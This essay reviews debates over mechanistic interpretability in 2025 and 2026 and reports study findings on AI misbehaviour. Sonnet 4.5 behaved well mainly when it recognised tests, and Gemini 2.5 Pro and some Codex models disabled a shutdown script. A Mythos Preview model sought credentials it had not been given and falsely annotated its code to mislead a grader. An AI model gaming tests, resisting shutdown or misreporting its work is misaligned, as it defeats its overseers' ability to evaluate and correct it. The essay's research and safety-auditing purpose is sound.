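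They then start with the simplest methods, such as rewording the prompt, reading the model's written reasoning, probing and steering. They develop something more complicated only if these fail. Casper had likewise refused to rate methods more highly for being difficult.

Researchers can still follow their curiosity, but the team sets a time limit, ideally two weeks. After that, they should look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real, and if they cannot find one, extend the deadline at most once or move on. The test can be as simple as predicting that a certain prompt change will stop a behaviour. The team does not want researchers to describe success only in interpretability's own terms. It finds "this SAE feature seems to represent awareness of being tested" less convincing than "steering with this direction makes the model blackmail people more often".

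### Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the tests it recognised

Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5 before its release seemed to show that it never misbehaved. In fact it had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took a pair of prompts, one indicating a test and the other a real user, and recorded the activations for each:

**v** = **a**(test) − **a**(real user)

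They then subtracted the direction **v** from the model's activations during the tests, and measured misbehaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better, although Nanda's team had expected them to make it easier to steer against such an abstract concept.

Google DeepMind concedes that the direction might contain some concepts related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. The team doubts this but considers it an important possibility to check. According to the post, several other directions stopped Sonnet 4.5 from mentioning that it was in a test but did not make it blackmail anyone, which makes the worry more pressing. If researchers keep trying directions until the model misbehaves, they will tend to choose ones that cause misbehaviour, so the team warns against choosing directions by their effect on the misbehaviour rate.

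In a later experiment, which Astral Codex Ten describes, Anthropic researchers found directions that push Sonnet 4.5 towards saying particular words. When they suppressed all the directions they could find for words about fakery, its blackmail rate in one test rose from 0% to 7%. This result makes a fluke less likely, but the same alternative explanation applies.

### Gemini and the shutdown script

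Nanda's team also investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and the instructions said the computer would shut down when the model asked for the next problem. The model could prevent this by disabling a script, and sometimes it did, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown.

Gemini sometimes put finishing the problems ahead of allowing its own shutdown, which could have been a sign of a drive for self-preservation. The team began by reading the model's written reasoning, which showed that it was confused because it could not do both. When the team changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, Gemini complied every time. The team ended its investigation there, without examining the model's activations.

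The explanation does not cover every model. Palisade, a research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex programming models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction. Nanda's team could not examine those models but speculated that they might treat the script as a coding puzzle.

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models' visible reasoning is becoming a weaker guide to their behaviour. When critics complained that the design of OpenAI's GPT-6 had weakened its written reasoning, some people suggested that interpretability could replace that reasoning as a way to monitor the model. According to Astral Codex Ten, interpretability experts replied that the field's methods were not yet good enough.

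Neither case is mechanistic interpretability in the strict sense, because Lindsey's team did not explain how the model used the activations they changed, and Nanda's team explained a behaviour without looking at activations. Nanda's team accepts this and does not much care what people call the work. The two cases therefore support the critics' claim that simple methods often suffice, and do little to show that tracing mechanisms is useful.

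### Objections to the new approach

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher formerly at OpenAI, objected in a comment on the post that the most important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them. Ngo feared that asking for a payoff within ten years would steer people away from this kind of work.

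According to the post, this might be true and some of the field should work this way, but curiosity-driven research probably already attracts too many people because they enjoy it. Rohin Shah, who works with Nanda at Google DeepMind, replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Neither of them offered much evidence about how many researchers the field needs for each kind of work.

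One of the post's examples supports Ngo. Lindsey's team spent a month or two on the vague question of what "the Assistant", the character that a chat model plays, is. They found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent it, and then thought of tasks for it, such as making models harder to jailbreak. Nanda's team admits that the project might have failed if it had started with a proxy task, but argues that Lindsey's group can justify exploring for longer because it has early access to new models and unusually good judgement.

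Yogesh raises a different objection in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026). Yogesh accepts that interpretability can aim both to explain models and to improve their scores on some task, but argues that researchers will end up pursuing scores at the expense of explanations. Researchers who study a model's internals do more work than those who just prompt it. If both compete on the same task, only the projects that win will survive, whether or not they taught anyone how the model works.

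Yogesh's example is a method from Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*. One copy of a model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Anthropic admits that researchers cannot tell which part of the activation led to a given description, and that the description may include things that are not there. So the method can produce useful leads without giving a mechanistic explanation.

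Nanda's team has a partial answer, because a proxy task can itself test understanding, as when researchers must find a hidden goal or predict the effect of an edit. The essay also names no promising line of research that anyone abandoned because of poor scores. Still, the contest showed that researchers could find a hidden goal by searching text, and the score alone would not show that they had done so.

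The post describes another way proxy tasks can mislead. A lie detector might do very well on a benchmark by catching models that write "I should lie now", but miss a model that deceives people strategically. The team's remedy is to keep looking for ways a method could succeed at the task without advancing the goal, and to replace the task when they find one. This depends on researchers noticing the problem, which is hard when the goal concerns models that do not yet exist.

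### Model internals in safety audits

In August 2025 Christopher Potts, who generally defends interpretability, admitted in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that he could not point to a success story for it in AI safety. He discussed OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, and developers found the causes through informal analysis and fixed it by changing the model's training and standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit or traced the problem to particular activations. Potts would still invest in interpretability for the long term. He expects behavioural tests to start failing as the stakes rise, and the Sonnet 4.5 tests soon failed in this way.

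By 2026 Anthropic was using model internals much more widely in its audits. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how Anthropic chose SAE features for concepts such as deception and cheating, and flagged training transcripts in which they were unusually active. An AI system grouped the transcripts and filtered out the uninteresting ones, and people reviewed the most worrying. In one transcript, a feature for "strategic manipulation" was active while the model searched the computer for its grading criteria. Nanda's team thinks SAEs are good for this kind of discovery. But the transcript also showed the search, so a monitor that read only the text might have caught it.

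The features' labels were an unreliable guide to what steering would do. In another episode, a feature for unsafe code was active while the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Strengthening this feature strongly suppressed the search, often because the model stopped and refused, although the label might suggest that the model would become more reckless.

Anthropic also trained an earlier version of the model to describe activations in plain English. The descriptions suggested that Mythos Preview was aware of being tested in at least some audit replies, usually without saying so. Signs of awareness, stated or not, appeared in 7.6% of these replies, compared with about 0.3% in a sample of ordinary internal coding sessions. In one training task, the instructions banned macros, small programs that automate steps. The model used them anyway and added a line to its code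 stating that it had not. According to the description, this was a trick to mislead a grader. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details, and they agreed only weakly with an ordinary probe for awareness of testing. SAEs missed some of the apparent reasoning about graders, perhaps because they were too small to learn the relevant feature.

The company also repeated the Sonnet 4.5 steering experiment on an early version of Mythos Preview, adding random directions as a control. Suppressing the model's awareness of being tested moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to help people misuse it. It had little effect on deception or power-seeking. The random directions generally had smaller effects, so disturbing the activations cannot explain the whole increase. But as Astral Codex Ten points out, nobody knows how much of the awareness the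 steering removed, so the model might misbehave even more often if it had none.

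## Whether a complex system can be explained from its parts, 2025 to 2026

Poor results so far might only mean that researchers need better tools. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a deeper objection in AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025). They doubt that anyone can explain an AI model by starting from its smallest parts and working up. Their argument has four premises:

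1. Complex systems, in which huge numbers of parts interact, have emergent properties that a few of the same parts would not have. AI models are complex systems.
2. Scientists study such systems at higher levels. Meteorologists do not track every molecule, and few psychologists explain behaviour neuron by neuron.
3. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes. Nobody could compress them into a paragraph without losing the edge cases, the unusual inputs that no simple rule covers.
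4. Risks often arise in those edge cases.

They conclude that researchers should study models from the top down, and that the field should get fewer resources and plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability will not succeed. Hendrycks writes that he has been pointing out its limitations for years. The article also cites the disappointing record of saliency maps, feature visualisation and SAEs, but bad methods would produce much the same record even if the task were possible.

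### Compressing a model and explaining one behaviour

The third premise is about compression by a factor of a billion, from a terabyte (a trillion bytes) to a paragraph (about a thousand bytes). Hendrycks and Hiscott add that if anyone could do this, engineers could probably make the model far smaller. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could tell whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved long ago.

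This is a good argument that no paragraph could replace the model, but an explanation of one behaviour doesn't have to replace it. Nanda's team explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown in a sentence (it had two conflicting instructions) and confirmed this by changing the prompt. That explanation doesn't need to cover other behaviours, such as how Gemini translates French.

Size alone is also a poor guide to how long an explanation must be. If a phone book held a terabyte of names, one paragraph about alphabetical order would still explain how to find any of them. If a model stores much of its knowledge in a similar way, a description of the lookup could be short even though the list is enormous. Hendrycks and Hiscott could reply that judging whether a request is dangerous is nothing like looking up a name, and that the messy rules of thumb Nanda's team suspects exist have no such index.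 How much of a model resembles a phone book is an empirical question.

The premise is a bigger problem for Amodei's hope for a scan that reveals whether a model has any tendency to deceive people. A single missed trigger could make the scan's result wrong, so a summary that drops rare cases is not good enough. Smith and colleagues' SAE experiment supports this worry, because the information that the SAEs lost mattered mostly on new kinds of prompt, where a safety team needs it most. GPT-4o's sycophancy, however, was a common behaviour that ordinary users noticed, so not all problems are edge cases.

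The article's best example is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Nanda, studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions, especially how it produces the letter that matches the right answer. They found a small set of components that mattered, some of which seemed to track an answer's position in the list, such as "second item". This account worked fairly well for ordinary questions labelled A to D, but when the researchers used random letters as labels, it explained only part of what the components did.

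Hendrycks and Hiscott stress that this partial explanation took months of intensive work. Their complaint about the effort required is fair, and the random letters are a small edge case of the kind they have in mind. But the study is weak evidence that the task is impossible, because the existing methods worked on a model of that size and were precise enough for the researchers to see where their explanation failed.

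### Weather, worms and readable parts

The weather is a poor analogy for a neural network. Meteorologists can summarise air by its temperature and pressure because one molecule of nitrogen is much like another, so averaging over them loses little. Neurons are not interchangeable, and nobody could work out from the average activation of a layer in InceptionV1 whether it had detected a wheel. A researcher who has a model's weights can also read and change every number in the model, whereas no meteorologist can read the position of every molecule.

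Brains are a better comparison, because their neurons differ from one another. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons since the 1980s, and people still argue about what the worm does and why. Henry thinks this is normal for a young science and doesn't make the worm a black box. The example still shows that a complete list of a system's parts doesn't explain the system. But the worm's wiring diagram leaves out much of how strongly its neurons affect each other, while AI researchers have a model's exact weights and can run the same input a thousand times with one number changed.

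Christopher Potts relies on this difference in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He replies to the sceptics that neural networks should be much easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, and that the difficulty of studying living things doesn't seem to discourage biologists. "Designed" is too strong, since nobody chose the weights, and determinism helps less than it seems to.

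An argument from 2022 appeals to computational irreducibility, the physicist Stephen Wolfram's idea that the only way to find out what some systems will do is to run every step. Wolfram's favourite example is Rule 30, which starts with a row containing one black cell and uses a simple fixed rule to produce each new row from the last. The process is deterministic and anyone can inspect every cell, yet Wolfram thinks there is no shortcut for predicting the middle of the pattern. If AI models are like this, no explanation shorter than the computation itself could predict everything they do.

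But even Rule 30 allows some shortcuts. The edges of the pattern move outwards by exactly one cell per row, so a cell 1,000 places from the start must stay white until row 1,000, and nobody needs to compute the rows in between to know this. Particular questions about a system can have short, reliable answers even if the system as a whole is irreducible. The argument therefore counts against a complete shortcut, but leaves open whether questions about deception or refusal have such answers.

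### Representation engineering and levels of explanation

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down alternative called representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped develop. Researchers using it study and change patterns of activity across many neurons. To study honesty, for example, they give a model pairs of prompts, one asking for honesty and the other for dishonesty. They record the activations and look for a direction that consistently separates the two, which they can then use for probing or steering. According to the article, this approach has made models more honest, more resistant to attacks and able to unlearn knowledge that could be misused.

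Hendrycks and Hiscott support this approach by noting that models often behave much as before when researchers remove entire layers. They infer that the organisation of the parts matters more than any single part. The finding could also mean that networks have spare parts. In that case the parts could still explain the behaviour, just as a plane that can fly on one of its two engines still flies because of its engines.

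Representation engineering and mechanistic interpretability often study the same objects. Olah and colleagues also proposed that features are directions across many neurons, and SAE features are directions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic found its test-awareness direction in Sonnet 4.5 by contrasting prompts, much as representation engineers do. A representation engineer can stop once a direction predicts or changes behaviour, but a mechanistic researcher still wants to know which earlier components produce it and what later components do with it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition draws the same distinction by requiring a step-by-step causal chain.

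The edge-case objection also applies to representation engineering. In a layer with 8,000 activations, a direction is a list of 8,000 numbers, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. Such a small summary of honesty in a terabyte-sized model will miss some kinds of lie. Hendrycks and Hiscott can still defend the direction as a useful tool, but a partial circuit could be useful despite its gaps too.

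Philosophers of science have long described mechanisms at several levels, which makes the choice between top-down and bottom-up explanation less stark. Carl Craver's *Explaining the Brain* (2007) gives the example of a mouse learning its way around a maze. A region of its brain forms a map, cells in that region strengthen their connections, and receptor molecules in those cells let the connections change. Each level helps explain the one above it, and nobody has to derive the mouse's route from its molecules.

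The car circuit in InceptionV1 is an explanation of this kind, because its parts are detectors for windows and wheels, several steps above individual multiplications. So the second premise is true but does not rule out mechanistic explanation. To rule it out, Hendrycks and Hiscott would also have to show that AI models have no describable parts at intermediate levels. They suggest that a model's operations may not rest on "a neat set of human-understandable concepts at all". Researchers began debating this in 2026.

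### Cammarata changes his mind

Nick Cammarata co-wrote *Zoom In*, which made the messy neurons of InceptionV1 famous. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In October 2026 he argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and much of the field had misread those neurons. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review report, *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape they share. If so, V shapes on other objects should activate it too.

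Cammarata also withdrew the original example of superposition, in which the network appeared to spread "car" across several dog neurons. He and Olah had assumed that later neurons would read "car" back from that combination. He now says that none do, and that he knows of no other published circuit like it.

He blames the illegible last layer of InceptionV1 on architectural problems and weak tools. With newer architectural improvements and the same model size and training data, he found 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that the small ones used coarser concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Under superposition, one would expect the small ones to pack unrelated things together instead. Elhage and colleagues' toy models still show that superposition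 can happen, so the dispute is about how much of it real networks contain.

Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. In 2023, an OpenAI project he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He thinks most of the apparent mixtures arise because neurons come to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

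He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The percentage alone is weak evidence, because a generous reader can find a connection between almost any examples, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with random directions showed.

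### Testing the descriptions

In November, Cammarata's colleagues reported stricter tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a "mixture-of-experts" model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons, called experts. In each layer, they kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neuron activations in the selected experts (7.8%) and set the rest to zero. The model's average prediction error (its loss) rose by only 2.9%.

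AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons by experimenting on them, and the team tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A second model used each description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model used the description to guess the neuron's activation token by token. Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions, and putting in the guessed activations repaired 73% of the damage that the team considered repairable. This test covered only strong activations.
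- A model wrote new text that excited the neurons more than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is easy, since even a vague description is enough to distinguish text about a shipwreck from random text. The other two are more impressive because they involve causal effects and new inputs, as Casper had asked. They are evidence against the idea that single neurons are hopeless units of explanation, at least when those neurons fire strongly.

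The small rise in loss is less reassuring about edge cases, because it is an average. If the loss started at 2.0, it rose by 0.058. That increase could be spread evenly, or it could fall entirely on one token in a hundred, raising the loss there by 5.8 and making the model about 330 times less likely to predict the right token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks for tests on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model must learn from the prompt. The post also proposes a good baseline, which is that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than someone could from reading the prompt alone.

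Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in these results. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. These commercial interests make independent tests of the results more valuable.

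### A smaller share and a larger number

One such test, inneratom-ai's *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), appeared on the forum LessWrong later in November. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In all four families of dense models, which have no router, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number overall.

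| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Both trends can hold because, from the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the total number of neurons grows 36-fold while the share needed falls by less than half. The smallest model has about 37,000 neurons and needs 37.9% of them, or 14,000. The largest has about 1.33 million and needs 21.5%, or 286,000.

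The average neuron matters on 38% of tokens in the smallest model and 22% in the largest, so someone studying a single neuron has fewer occasions to explain in the largest model. But whole predictions are harder to explain in that model. At one second per neuron, reading the labels behind one token would take about four hours in the smallest model and more than three days nonstop in the largest. AI agents could read faster, and a question about one behaviour may involve far fewer neurons than the whole prediction. inneratom-ai credits the research group Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits built from neurons can be both small and faithful to the model.

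In the post, inneratom-ai also questions how far Goodfire's 7.8% generalises. That figure leaves out a "shared expert", a block of neurons that processes every token. With this block included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, though ranking all the neurons together lowers this to 12%. In two other mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens that reached them. inneratom-ai has not checked this in Goodfire's model and has not yet tested Cammarata's 90%.

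### Labels and behaviour

Three prominent researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before the technical paper came out. Potts said that it was little more than a hunch and made the underlying problems no easier, according to Newsroom America's summary. Nanda called the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that he also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on AI safety theory, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models.

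Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because labeling a neuron doesn't explain what the model does with it. Suppose one neuron fires when a user asks about a poison and another when the user claims to be a chemistry teacher. The same two labels could be perfect both in a model that refuses the request and in one that answers it. The models differ in the weights that combine the two signals. Among 286,000 neurons there are about 41 billion possible pairs, before counting larger groups. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.
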